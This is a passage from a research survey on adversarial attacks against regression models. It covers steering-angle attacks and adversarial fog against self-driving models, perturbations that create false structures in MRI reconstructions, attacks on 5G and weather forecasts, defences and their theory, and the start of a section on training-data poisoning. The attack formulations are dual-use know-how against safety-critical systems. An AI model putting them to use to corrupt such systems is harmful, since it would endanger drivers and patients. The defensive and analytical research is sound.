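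Deng and colleagues assume that someone attacking a real car has planted malware, perhaps through a software update, which alters each camera image before it reaches the model. They also tested black-box attacks, with one of the other two models as the surrogate. The average success rate dropped to about 4%, and the highest was 30%, for a universal perturbation built on VGG16 and applied to DAVE-2. They suggest that attacks transfer poorly because regression models trained for the same task may learn different functions, whereas classifiers tend to learn similar boundaries. The threshold may also explain part of the drop, since a transferred perturbation that moves the angle by 0.2 counts as a failure. In Meng and colleagues' EEG experiments, perturbations transferred but caused smaller shifts.

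None of the four defences in the comparison stopped all five attacks. Adversarial training lowered IT-FGSM's success rate on Epoch to 39.3% at best, but the other four attacks still succeeded on at least 89% of images. Defensive distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the outputs and internal features of the old one, cut IT-FGSM's rate to about 10% and weakened Opt. A monitor for unusual load on the graphics processor could detect IT-FGSM and Opt, which compute gradients for every frame, but would probably miss universal perturbations, which add almost no computation.

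The fourth defence, feature squeezing, reduces an image's colour depth or smooths its pixels, then raises an alarm if the prediction changes too much. At its best setting it detected 78% of attacks but also flagged 5% of ordinary frames, which averages one false alarm a second for a camera that records 20 frames a second. Later work changed the models themselves. *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness of Steering Angle Prediction with Attention Mechanism* (2022) reports that adding attention modules, which weight some parts of an image more heavily, reduced the growth in error under FGSM and PGD attacks by up to 56%.

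### Adversarial fog

In *A Little Fog for a Large Turn*, Machiraju and Balasubramanian change the weather in the picture instead of adding faint noise. They start with CycleGAN, a method that learns to translate images from one type to another without matched pairs. One network, $\phi$, turns sunny road scenes into foggy ones, and a second turns them back, which keeps the first from erasing the scene. They then add a term that rewards $\phi$ for misleading a steering model $N$:

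$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{CycleGAN}} + \alpha\,\big(\theta - |N(\phi(x)) - N(x)|\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the target minimum deviation, 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees), and $\alpha = 0.2$ balances realistic fog against a large steering error. The attack is white-box because training $\phi$ requires gradients from $N$.

Because $\theta$ is a constant, it does not affect the gradient, and the loss keeps falling as the deviation grows beyond 0.5 radians. In Meng and colleagues' CW-R attack, by contrast, the penalty stops at zero once the output has moved far enough. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report different image quality for different values of $\theta$. The formula does not explain this, so the cause may be when they stopped training or chance variation between runs.

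The attack does not limit the norm of the perturbation. Fog changes almost every pixel, and the foggy pictures had a PSNR of only about 14 decibels against the clear ones. A perturbation is acceptable if a person would still steer the same way. Ten participants compared the fog with photographs of real fog, and on average about 48% found it realistic enough.

The targets were two models, AutoPilot and Comma AI, whose ordinary root-mean-square errors were about 0.21 and 0.23 radians. In adversarial fog their predictions moved by an average of 1.81 and 1.88 radians, more than 100 degrees of steering-wheel rotation. Much of this came from the extra term in the loss, which added 1.09 radians for AutoPilot and 0.76 for Comma AI compared with fog from plain CycleGAN. Retraining the models on foggy images reduced the average deviations to 0.17 and 0.20 radians. That test used foggy versions of the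 test images but no new generator trained to defeat the retrained models, so it shows protection only against a known kind of fog.

### Reconstructing medical images

An MRI scanner measures the strengths of the coarse and fine wave patterns (spatial frequencies) that make up an image, and software reconstructs the image from them. A complete set of measurements could take hours, so scanners record only some of the frequencies. If the image $x$ has $N$ pixels, the scanner supplies $y = Ax$, a list of $m$ measurements with $m < N$, and many images fit the same list. Classical software picks a simple one. Total variation minimisation, for example, picks one with little change between neighbouring pixels. A neural network instead learns from earlier scans which image is likely, which makes reconstruction a regression problem with one output per pixel.

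Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, tested six such networks, four for MRI and two for computed tomography (CT). An earlier preprint of the same work, *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019), gives one version of the attack as

$$\max_r\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(y + Ar) - f(y)\|_2^2 - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|r\|_2^2$$

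where $f$ is the network and $r$ is a perturbation of the image. The second term penalises large perturbations but sets no firm budget. The search uses the network's gradients and starts from a random $r$.

Antun and colleagues showed the damage in pictures and gave no error figures. On Deep MRI, a network for heart scans, an invisible perturbation produced a false structure that a doctor could not easily dismiss. On AUTOMAP, a network for brain scans, noise-like perturbations gradually erased a small heart symbol that the researchers had drawn into the image. Adding random noise to the Deep MRI perturbation did not remove the false structure, so the attack did not depend on exact values. The classical method still produced good images from the same altered inputs. Antun and colleagues concluded that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstruction methods.

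Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, offer an explanation. The kernel of $A$ is the set of image changes that leave the measurements exactly the same. Suppose two images $x$ and $x'$ differ by a change close to the kernel, so that their measurements differ by only a small distance $\zeta$. If a network $f$ nevertheless recovers each image to within $\eta$, then

$$\frac{\|f(Ax) - f(Ax')\|}{\|Ax - Ax'\|} \ \ge\ \frac{\|x - x'\| - 2\eta}{\zeta}$$

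Suppose two images differ by 1 because one contains a small lesion, their measurements differ by 0.01, and the network recovers each image to within 0.1. The network's output must then change at least 80 times as much as its input. A network that can show a lesion the scanner barely detects will also show a false one when a small measurement error resembles the lesion's effect on the measurements. Gottschling and colleagues found a milder version of this with random noise. They drew 100 noise patterns, picked the most damaging by eye, and saw a false dark area in Deep MRI's output.

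### The dispute over stability

Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from white-box attacks on more than 25 networks. They limited the L2 norm of the changes to the measurements and, unlike Antun and colleagues, attacked the classical method, total variation minimisation, directly. They did this by writing the minimisation as a long chain of steps through which they could compute gradients. They found the networks at least as robust as the classical method in every setting they tried, including real knee scans.

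Genzel and colleagues suggest that missing noise in the training data caused the earlier failures. In a simple test with handwritten digits, a network trained on noiseless measurements broke down when the adversarial noise reached about 15% of the size of the measurements, while the same network trained with random noise did not. But missing noise cannot explain all of the earlier failures, because AUTOMAP was among the unstable networks and, according to Antun and colleagues, its training data included noise.

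Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel (2021), in *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing*, show how both sets of findings can be true. They built perturbations for each of four reconstruction methods, using ten knee scans, and tested every perturbation on all four methods. Perturbations built for a network called U-Net only mildly damaged a classical method's reconstructions, as Antun and colleagues had found. Perturbations built for the classical method damaged its reconstructions severely and had little effect on U-Net's, so the classical method had looked stable because nobody had built perturbations for it. Darestani and colleagues do not rank the methods, since their search may have found the worst perturbation for one method and missed it for another.

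Newer networks have the same weakness. *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction* (Han, 2024) attacks diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise step by step, and produces false grey matter that people find hard to detect. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (Buğday, Saeys and Peck, 2026) presents a white-box attack that inserts a false detail chosen in advance, a short white line at the centre of the reconstruction, while keeping the rest close to the original. The attack takes 150 small gradient steps under an L-infinity budget of $10^{-6}$ on the raw measurements.

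That budget is hard to interpret without the scale of the measurements, so Buğday and colleagues also converted the measurements into basic images with an inverse Fourier transform and compared the images from before and after the attack. The table gives this input difference and the difference in the network's output, both as normalised root-mean-square errors averaged over the data set. "Multi-coil" scanners record with several receivers at once.

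| Network and scan | Input difference | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The outputs changed at least ten times as much as the inputs, and the damage often spread well beyond the line. In some knee scans, the joint changed shape. Buğday and colleagues infer that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations, but they did not test random noise of the same size. Genzel and colleagues found their networks very resistant to such noise. Buğday and colleagues consider the dispute over stability unsettled. The experiments so far support only the claim that both networks and classical methods can fail when an attack targets them directly.

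### Signal loss in a simulated 5G network

The wireless experiment used a much simpler model, a linear regression. In *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025) simulated a 5G base station on a Boston street, with buildings that block and reflect its signal. Their data set has 105,842 records, one for each simulated user the signal reached. The model predicts path loss, which is how much the signal weakens between the station and the user, from features such as distance, arrival time and received power. They argue that an attacker who inflated these predictions could cause the network to cut users off.

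A white-box FGSM attack on nearly all the records raised the mean squared error by 33%, from 38.51 to 51.40. The typical error grew from about 6.2 to 7.2 decibels. The share of variation the model explained ($R^2$) fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

The budget is hard to interpret because the paper prints it as $1^{-10}$, which presumably means $10^{-10}$, and does not state whether the features kept their original units. If they did, the change would be negligible for a distance in metres but perhaps large for a received power in watts, which is already tiny.

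Legashev and colleagues then trained classifiers to recognise altered records. The best, LightGBM, reached a precision and recall of about 98%. After they removed the records it flagged, the mean squared error was 37.55, slightly lower than before the attack. This result looks stronger than it is because the classifier had trained on examples of the same attack, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could look for perturbations it misses. The final error also covers only the 5,029 records that remained, while the fifth of the data set aside for testing would contain about 21,000. The detector may therefore have restored accuracy by leaving most users without a prediction.

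### Weather and energy forecasts

Researchers had studied attacks on forecasting models some years earlier. According to Legashev and colleagues, Mode and Hoque found in 2020 that regression models for multivariate time series were vulnerable, and Santana and colleagues tried in 2021 to detect attacks on solar power forecasts. In 2026 Kortmann and Cramer measured how much false electricity price forecasts would cost a factory.

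Weather forecasting has become a more important target as AI models begin to outperform traditional forecasts, which solve the equations of atmospheric physics. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) introduces an attack on models such as Google DeepMind's GenCast. GenCast builds each forecast from random noise over many steps, then uses it as input for the next forecast, so an attacker has to compute gradients through a long chain of calculations. The attack subtly changes the weather measurements given to the model. Forecasters collect these from many organisations, which gives an attacker many places to tamper with them.

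In *Forecasting Fails*, Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025) alter the data at a later point. Their method, WAAPO, changes the initial conditions, the description of the atmosphere from which a forecast starts, to steer the forecast towards the attacker's chosen target. The results stayed close to the target even when the researchers restricted the perturbation.

The atmosphere is chaotic, and a small real change in today's weather can grow into a large difference next week, so a weather model isn't necessarily defective if small changes in its input greatly alter its forecast. But when a measurement is falsified, as with a falsified floor area, the whole shift in the output is error. Both attacks change only the data given to the model, and a forecasting centre's routine quality checks might catch some false readings. No weather models are certifiably robust yet, so *Adversarial Observations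 in Weather Forecasting* recommends delaying their large-scale use unless forecasters can fully trust the data.

### Which output errors cause harm

The same error can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it occurs and how long it lasts. By simple geometry, a car whose front wheels turn one degree too far at 90 km/h would be about 2 metres off course after one second, enough to leave its lane. At 18 km/h, it would be 8 centimetres off. An error of one degree at the steering wheel matters much less because the front wheels turn only about a fifteenth as far. At 90 km/h, that would put the car about 13 centimetres off course after a second.

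How long an error lasts matters just as much. If the one-degree error at the front wheels lasts for a single frame, a twentieth of a second, the car moves sideways by about half a centimetre at 90 km/h, and the next correct prediction can bring it back. A universal perturbation can push the steering the same way in every frame, so it is more dangerous than its success rate on separate frames suggests. Deng and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.3 partly by drawing the car's path onto a road image, where a deviation of that size clearly led the wrong way. They did not simulate the drive, in which each wrong turn would change the next camera image.

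Average error is a poor measure of such cases. Machiraju and Balasubramanian report that Comma AI's deviation after training on fog averaged 0.2 radians, with a spread of 0.7. If that spread is a standard deviation, a minority of frames must still have produced very large errors, because deviations cannot be negative.

In medical imaging, a smaller error can do more harm than a larger one. The strongest perturbation that Antun and colleagues applied to Deep MRI ruined the picture so obviously that a doctor would reject it, while the weakest left a plausible false structure. Darestani and colleagues say that details of ten pixels or fewer can matter for a diagnosis. If an attack erased a ten-pixel lesion from a 320 × 320 scan by changing each of those pixels by half the brightness range, the PSNR would be about 46 decibels, better than the average for any of the attacked reconstructions in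 experiments by Buğday and colleagues. They also tried to detect their attack by comparing each network's output with a classical reconstruction, but the scores for attacked and ordinary scans overlapped almost completely.

The harm also depends on what the error resembles. *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review of clinical studies, describes how too much smoothing can imitate the smudged look of a tumour and lead to a false alarm. Losing a faint detail near the edge of the prostate can hide a real tumour. Even when the reconstruction is stable, another model that reads the scan can still misread it. Genzel and colleagues found perturbations that left a digit recognisable in the reconstruction but made a classifier misread it, even when the classical method produced the reconstruction.

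An extra decibel of error in predicted path loss would matter most to users whose signal is already close to failing, but Legashev and colleagues did not measure how many would lose their connection. Average error is also a poor measure of harm in weather forecasting. An average wind error of 0.04 metres per second across 1,000 towns is harmless if every town's forecast is off by that amount, but the same average could also come from an error of 40 metres per second in one town, leaving it without warning of a hurricane.

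## Protecting regression models against altered inputs

To defend a regression model, a developer tries to lower its adversarial risk, which is its expected error under the worst perturbation of each input. Nobody can compute that error exactly for a large neural network, so most researchers report only the damage done by the attacks they tried. Linear regression is an exception because its worst-case error has a short exact formula, which also helps explain the defences for larger models.

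### The worst case for a linear model

A linear model with weights $w$ predicts $w \cdot x$. Under squared error, its adversarial risk is

$$\rho(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \big(y - w \cdot (x+\delta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, solve the maximisation inside the brackets. Let $e = y - w \cdot x$ be the residual, the model's error before the attack. The perturbation turns it into $e - w \cdot \delta$, so the attacker wants $w \cdot \delta$ to be as large as possible, with the opposite sign to $e$. Hölder's inequality limits the size of $w \cdot \delta$ to $\varepsilon \|w\|_q$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, and some perturbation within the budget always reaches that limit. The worst squared error is therefore

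$$\big(|e| + \varepsilon \|w\|_q\big)^2$$

The norm $\|w\|_q$ of the weights is the dual of the norm that measures the budget. An L-infinity budget pairs with the L1 norm of the weights, an L1 budget with the L-infinity norm, and an L2 budget with the L2 norm.

Suppose a linear regression model has weights (3, −2, 1), its prediction is 0.5 too low, and the attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.1. The L1 norm of the weights is 6, so the attacker can move the prediction by up to 0.6. The perturbation (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1) lowers the prediction by that amount, which increases the residual from 0.5 to 1.1 and the squared error from 0.25 to 1.21. With an L2 budget of 0.1, the squared error would reach only about 0.76.

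The formula holds for any data distribution, as long as the model is linear and the true answer does not change. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) extends it from squared error to other convex losses.

A model can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still have a high adversarial risk if the L1 norm of its weights is large. Ribeiro and Schön illustrate this with $d$ weak features, each equal to $y/\sqrt{d}$ plus noise with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. A model that gives every feature a weight of $1/\sqrt{d}$ has a mean squared error of $1/d$, which shrinks as features are added, but the L1 norm of its weights is $\sqrt{d}$. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 can shift the prediction by 1 when there are 100 features, which is ten times the model's typical error, and by 10 when there are 10,000.

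Part of that growth occurs because the features get smaller as $d$ grows, so a budget of 0.1 is about 0.7 standard deviations of a feature in the first case and 7 in the second. If the budget is instead a tenth of a standard deviation, the attacker can shift the prediction by about 0.14 in both cases. But the model's typical error falls from 0.1 to 0.01, so the attack still does more damage relative to that error in the second case.

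### Adversarial training, lasso and ridge

Statisticians have long kept weights small for other reasons. Ridge regression adds a multiple of the squared L2 norm of the weights to the mean squared error, and lasso adds a multiple of their L1 norm, which also sets many weights to exactly zero. Adversarial training of a linear model minimises the average of $(|e_i| + \varepsilon\|w\|_q)^2$ over the training examples. Multiplied out, this is

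$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 \;+\; 2\varepsilon\|w\|_q \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i| \;+\; \varepsilon^2\|w\|_q^2$$

The last term is a ridge penalty if the budget uses the L2 norm, and the square of the lasso penalty if it uses L-infinity. The middle term is more complicated because it multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the errors.

Ribeiro and colleagues give conditions under which the complication disappears. They assume that every true answer is positive, each feature averages zero over the training data, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its true answer. Then every residual is positive, and the average residual equals the average answer whatever the weights are, so the middle term becomes a constant times the norm of the weights. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget then has the same solution as lasso for some penalty strength, although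 no formula converts between the budget and the penalty strength. The same argument connects L2 budgets with ridge. The match is approximate under the looser condition that the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. On a data set of 442 diabetes patients, lasso and L-infinity adversarial training produced almost indistinguishable weights.

Adversarial training and ridge regression behave differently when the attack budget or ridge penalty is very small or very large. Suppose a model has one training example, with a feature vector of length 1 and a true answer of 1, and predicts $a$. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ minimises $(|1-a| + \varepsilon |a|)^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is below 1, raising $a$ towards 1 always lowers the error faster than it raises the penalty, so the model fits the example exactly. If $\varepsilon$ is above 1, the best prediction is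 0. Ridge regression with penalty strength $\lambda$ predicts $1/(1+\lambda)$, which falls gradually as $\lambda$ increases.

Ribeiro and colleagues prove that the same jump occurs in larger problems when there are more features than training examples and no example is a linear combination of the others. Below a threshold they can compute from the data, training with any positive budget gives the same linear model, the one with the smallest dual norm among all those that fit the training data exactly. Ridge and lasso approach such a fit only as their penalty goes to zero.

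Adversarial training also has a practical advantage over lasso because a suitable L-infinity budget doesn't depend on how noisy the answers are. The right lasso penalty does depend on the noise level, which the developer usually doesn't know. Ribeiro and colleagues prove this for data that follow a linear model plus noise, and their guarantee covers predictions at the training inputs. On a data set that relates wheat genes to plant traits, a budget chosen this way did about as well as lasso with a penalty tuned by cross-validation.

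### A stability penalty for neural networks

A neural network has no such formula for its worst case, so Nguyen and Raff penalise it during training when small random changes to an input move its output too far. The penalty uses their nearest-neighbour estimate of how much change is legitimate.

For a training example $(x_i, y_i)$ whose nearest neighbour is $(x_i', y_i')$, the method draws 100 random perturbations $\Delta$ from a ball around $x_i$. The radius of the ball is a constant $c$ times the distance to the neighbour, so it shrinks where the data are dense. The penalty is

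$$\Omega_i = \mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\Big[(f(x_i) - f(x_i+\Delta))^2 \cdot \mathbf{1}\big\{|f(x_i) - f(x_i+\Delta)| > |y_i - y_i'|\big\}\Big]$$

The second factor is 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise. If two neighbouring houses sold for prices $10,000 apart, a random change that moves the valuation by $8,000 incurs no penalty. A change that moves it by $15,000 is penalised on the full $15,000, including the part below the $10,000 threshold. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times this penalty.

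For a linear model without the threshold, the average squared change from random perturbations is proportional to $\|w\|_2^2$, so the method reduces to ridge regression. Its weakness is that random perturbations rarely point in the most damaging direction, especially with hundreds of features. Nguyen and Raff acknowledge that their samples may miss the region where adversarial examples lie. Gradient regularisation, the rival method in their experiments, penalises the slope of the loss instead. For a linear model with squared error and an L-infinity budget, it reproduces the first two terms of the adversarial training objective but omits the third.

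Nguyen and Raff tested the defences on six tasks from five public data sets:

- house prices in Boston (506 records, 13 features);
- the number of murders in US communities (2,215 records, 101 features);
- the position of a CT slice along the body (53,500 records, 384 features);
- a risk score for software that may be malicious (107,856 records, 482 features);
- the decay of a ship's compressor and of its turbine, two tasks from one simulated data set (11,934 records, 16 features).

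Each network had one hidden layer. The attacker knew the model and could change every normalised feature by up to 0.1, using either FGSM or ten steps of PGD. The two attacks gave similar results on most tasks. The table shows mean squared errors on clean inputs and under PGD, averaged over six training runs.

| Task | No defence, clean | No defence, PGD | Stability penalty, clean | Stability penalty, PGD | Gradient regularisation, PGD |
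|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 | 37.3 |
| Murders | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 | 1,910 |
| CT slice position | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 | 376 |
| Malware risk | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 | 0.157 |
| Compressor decay | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 | 0.0142 |
| Turbine decay | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 | 0.0133 |

The stability penalty had the lowest error under attack on five of the six tasks. On the Boston data, it roughly halved the error under attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also reduced the error under attack on the CT data, but raised the clean error by about half. The sevenfold improvement on the murder data comes mainly from a better fit, because the undefended model was already very inaccurate without an attack. A loss function that gives less weight to outliers did nearly as well on that data, with an error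 of 354 under PGD. The difference on the turbine task is much smaller than the variation between training runs.

Even with the stability penalty, the attack multiplied the compressor model's error by 38. The attack was fairly mild, since PGD took only ten steps from a single starting point and the developers had tuned the defences against attacks of the size used in the test. The results suggest that the penalty reduces damage, but they do not show how the models would perform against a more thorough search for damaging inputs.

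### What a certificate can promise

Some defences for classifiers come with certificates, which are proofs that no perturbation within the budget can change the predicted label. For a regression model, there is no equivalent guarantee that the output won't change, unless the model gives the same output for all nearby inputs. For this reason, Nguyen and Raff saw no obvious way in 2018 to adapt the classifier methods to regression.

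A Lipschitz bound offers a weaker promise that suits regression. A function is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if its output never changes by more than $K$ times the size of the change to its input:

$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le K\|\delta\|$$

An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can then shift the output by at most $K\varepsilon$. For a linear model, the smallest valid $K$ is the dual norm of the weights. In the earlier example it is 6, which gives the same maximum shift of 0.6. If the user can tolerate a shift of 0.3, the model is safe for budgets up to 0.05. The bound covers only the shift caused by the attack, so the total error can be as large as the bound plus the model's original error.

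A single constant for the whole input space must cover the steepest part of the function, so it can be far too pessimistic elsewhere. A house-price model's predictions might change sharply with floor area among small city flats and barely at all among large country houses. Nguyen and Raff would prefer a separate constant for each region, but they knew of no method that enforces one. Their penalty encourages this kind of local stability but doesn't guarantee it for any particular input.

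### The best possible rate

How much can any defence achieve? Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, answer this for nonparametric regression, which assumes that the true function $f$ is smooth but not that it has a particular form, such as a straight line. They derive the minimax rate, the speed at which the error of the best possible estimator shrinks with more data when $f$ is the hardest function in the class. For squared error it is

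$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

up to constant factors. Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $d$ the number of features and $\beta$ the smoothness of $f$, with higher values for functions that have more well-behaved derivatives.

The second term is the usual rate without an attacker. The first comes from the attack and does not shrink with more data. Even someone who knew $f$ perfectly would see only the altered input $x'$ and would answer $f(x')$ when the correct answer was $f(x)$. With $\beta = 2$, $d = 4$ and 10,000 examples, the second term is 0.01, and the first term matches it when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. An attack smaller than this leaves the rate unchanged. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the first term is 0.04, and more data would barely help.

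The theorem assumes that the training data are clean, the inputs are spread fairly evenly over a unit cube, and the noise in the responses has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. It also assumes that the attacker can shift inputs along at least one fixed direction by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, which the usual norm limits on perturbations all allow.

Peng and Yang also construct an estimator that reaches this rate. It divides the cube into cells and fits a polynomial to the training data around the centre of each cell. If the attack is large, the cells and the neighbourhoods used for fitting must grow in proportion to $\varepsilon$, so that the estimate averages over more data. The developer must know $\varepsilon$ and $\beta$ to use this version. A second version adapts to the data, and its rate is worse by at most a logarithmic factor. Peng and Yang leave open whether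 adversarial training reaches the same rate.

### The harm done by an exact fit

Large neural networks often fit their training data exactly, noise included, and still predict well on new inputs. Some nonparametric estimators do the same and reach the best possible convergence rate when there is no attacker. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026), Peng and Yang prove that estimators that fit their training data exactly no longer reach the best possible rate when an attacker can alter the inputs.

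Suppose the true function is zero everywhere and the training answers are pure noise. A model that fits them exactly has an error at each training input equal to the noise there. These errors may occupy tiny spikes that an ordinary test input almost never hits. An attacker, however, can move a test input onto the worst spike within reach. The number of training inputs within reach is roughly proportional to $n\varepsilon^d$, and while this number is small, the exact fit adds a term of that size to the minimax rate:

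$$\varepsilon^{2\min(1,\beta)} + n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)} + n\varepsilon^d$$

In the example with 10,000 training points and four features, the new term reaches 0.01 at a budget of about 0.03, compared with a budget of 0.1 for the best estimator without an exact fit. At a budget of 0.1, the attacker can typically reach a training point, and the error stops shrinking with more data. At larger budgets, the error grows in proportion to $\log(n\varepsilon^d)$, so more training data makes the model worse by giving the attacker more spikes to choose from. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size.

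This theorem keeps the 2025 assumptions about smoothness and evenly spread inputs and requires normally distributed noise. It also covers models that miss each training answer by up to a fixed multiple of the noise's standard deviation. If the permitted error is larger than a suitable multiple of $\sqrt{\log n}$, the harm disappears. The extra term comes entirely from noise in the answers, so the result gives no reason to avoid an exact fit when the answers are noiseless.

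Peng and Yang saw the pattern in simulations with one input feature. For the curve $x^3 - x$ and 80 training examples, an attack with a budget of 0.05 raised the median squared error of an ordinary local polynomial fit from 0.072 to 0.158. For an estimator designed to fit the training data exactly, the error rose from 0.093 to 0.827. On a second curve, with a budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 examples lowered the local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the exact fit's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

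They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the training data, its ordinary test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, although the later figures varied widely between random splits of the data. Ordinary error was lowest after about 30 passes, and error under attack was lowest after about 20. With seven predictors the damage was smaller, as the theory suggests, because training points lie further apart in more dimensions.

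Adversarial training can itself produce an exact fit to the training data if its budget is below Ribeiro and colleagues' threshold. For linear data with normal noise and enough examples, they show that the budget needed for their accuracy guarantee is above that threshold, so a well-chosen budget avoids an exact fit.

### Games between learner and attacker

Game theory can model the aims and costs of a targeted attacker, such as a homeowner who exaggerates a house's features to get a higher valuation, whereas adversarial risk does not describe such an attacker. The learner can then choose a model that accounts for how the attacker will respond to it.

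In an early example from 2013, Grosshans and colleagues studied tampering with regression models as a game between a single learner and a single attacker. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) applies a game of this kind to wine records, with an attacker who alters the inputs once the model is in use. In a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and the other responds after seeing the move. Here the learner commits to a model first, knowing the attacker's cost of altering each wine's record.

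Tong, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, consider an attacker who faces several learners at once, as when a spammer sends the same message past many companies' filters. The attacker sees all the models and chooses one altered input for all of them. The attacker's cost is the squared distance between each prediction and a target $z$, plus $\lambda$ times the squared size of the alteration. With a single linear model, the attacker's best response works out as

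$$\delta = \frac{z - w \cdot x}{\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

This moves the prediction a fraction $\|w\|_2^2/(\lambda + \|w\|_2^2)$ of the way to the target, so smaller weights again give the attacker less influence. For the weights (3, −2, 1), $\|w\|_2^2$ is 14, so the attacker covers half the distance if $\lambda = 14$ and a tenth if $\lambda = 126$.

Tong and colleagues prove that, once each learner takes this response into account, the game reduces to one among the learners alone. They assume that everyone knows $\lambda$ and the probability of an attack, that all learners choose from the same closed, bounded and convex set of models, and that no feature in the training data is a linear combination of the others. The learners' cost functions are still too complicated to analyse, so Tong and colleagues replace them with upper bounds. The simplified game has exactly one equilibrium in which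 all learners choose the same model, and convex optimisation can find it. In their experiments, the equilibrium models withstood attacks much better than ordinary regularised regression. The uniqueness result applies only to the simplified game, so the original game may have other equilibria.

In *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) return to a model with one learner and one attacker but drop the assumption that the attacker's problem is convex or has a single best solution. Their method is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with another inside it. In the inner problem, the attacker alters some records to bring the predictions close to a target. In the outer problem, the learner chooses weights that minimise the error on both the unaltered and the altered records. If several alterations serve the attacker equally well, they assume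 the attacker chooses the one that is worst for the learner.

This method searches numerically for weights that meet conditions taken from earlier work, which a locally best solution must satisfy in a suitable setting. The search may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best one. The paper has no theorem of its own about the method.

To keep the alterations plausible, Benfield and colleagues require the cosine similarity between the original and altered records to stay above a threshold. However, cosine similarity compares only the records' directions and ignores their magnitudes. Doubling every feature in a record, for example, doubles the prediction of a linear model without an intercept, but the altered record still has a similarity of 1 to the original. An attacker could therefore raise a valuation without violating the limit.

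Benfield and colleagues tested the method on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, altering a tenth of the test records to try to raise the predictions to two standard deviations above the true values. At its best settings, the method had a lower error than ordinary linear regression and an older game-based method. Those settings let the simulated attacker alter only one record during training for the wines and two for the houses. When the attacker could alter many more, the error generally rose to about that of ordinary regression, because the model was trained against a stronger attacker than the one in the test. Benfield and colleagues divided the data only into training and test sets, so they appear to have identified the best settings from the test results. A developer who had to choose settings in advance might do worse.

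They also propose using the simulated attacks to find vulnerable features. The attacker barely changed the wines' chloride content, which they take to mean that slightly misreporting chlorides is enough to fool the model. But in Tong and colleagues' formula, the attacker changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so chlorides may have barely changed because they have little effect on the prediction.

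## Poisoning the training data of regression models

The defences in the previous section assume that the training data are trustworthy. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts these data and doesn't need access to the model once it is in use. Controlling a few of the people, companies or sensors that supply the data may be enough.

### The two-level problem

A poisoning attacker cannot set the model's weights directly. The attacker chooses training points, and the weights depend on those points through training. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, write this as one optimisation problem inside another:

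$$\max_{D_p}\ W(D', \theta_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_p \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ L(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\ \theta)$$

In the inner problem, the developer trains the model as usual, finding the parameters $\theta_p$ that minimise the loss $L$ on the clean data $D_{tr}$ and the poisoned points $D_p$ together. In the outer problem, the attacker picks $D_p$ to maximise $W$, the trained model's error on a set of clean records $D'$. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) call the attacker the leader and the model the follower. The attacker moves first here, whereas the learner moved first in the Stackelberg game of the previous section.

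Suppose a model predicts a house's price as a constant times its size, with both scaled to run from 0 to 1. For twelve accurate records, the squared sizes add up to 4 and the products of size and price add up to 3.2, so the fitted constant is 3.2/4 = 0.8. Adding one false record with size 1 and price 0 lowers it to 3.2/5 = 0.64. A false record with size 0.5 and price 0 would lower it only to about 0.75, because a record with an extreme feature value affects the fit more.

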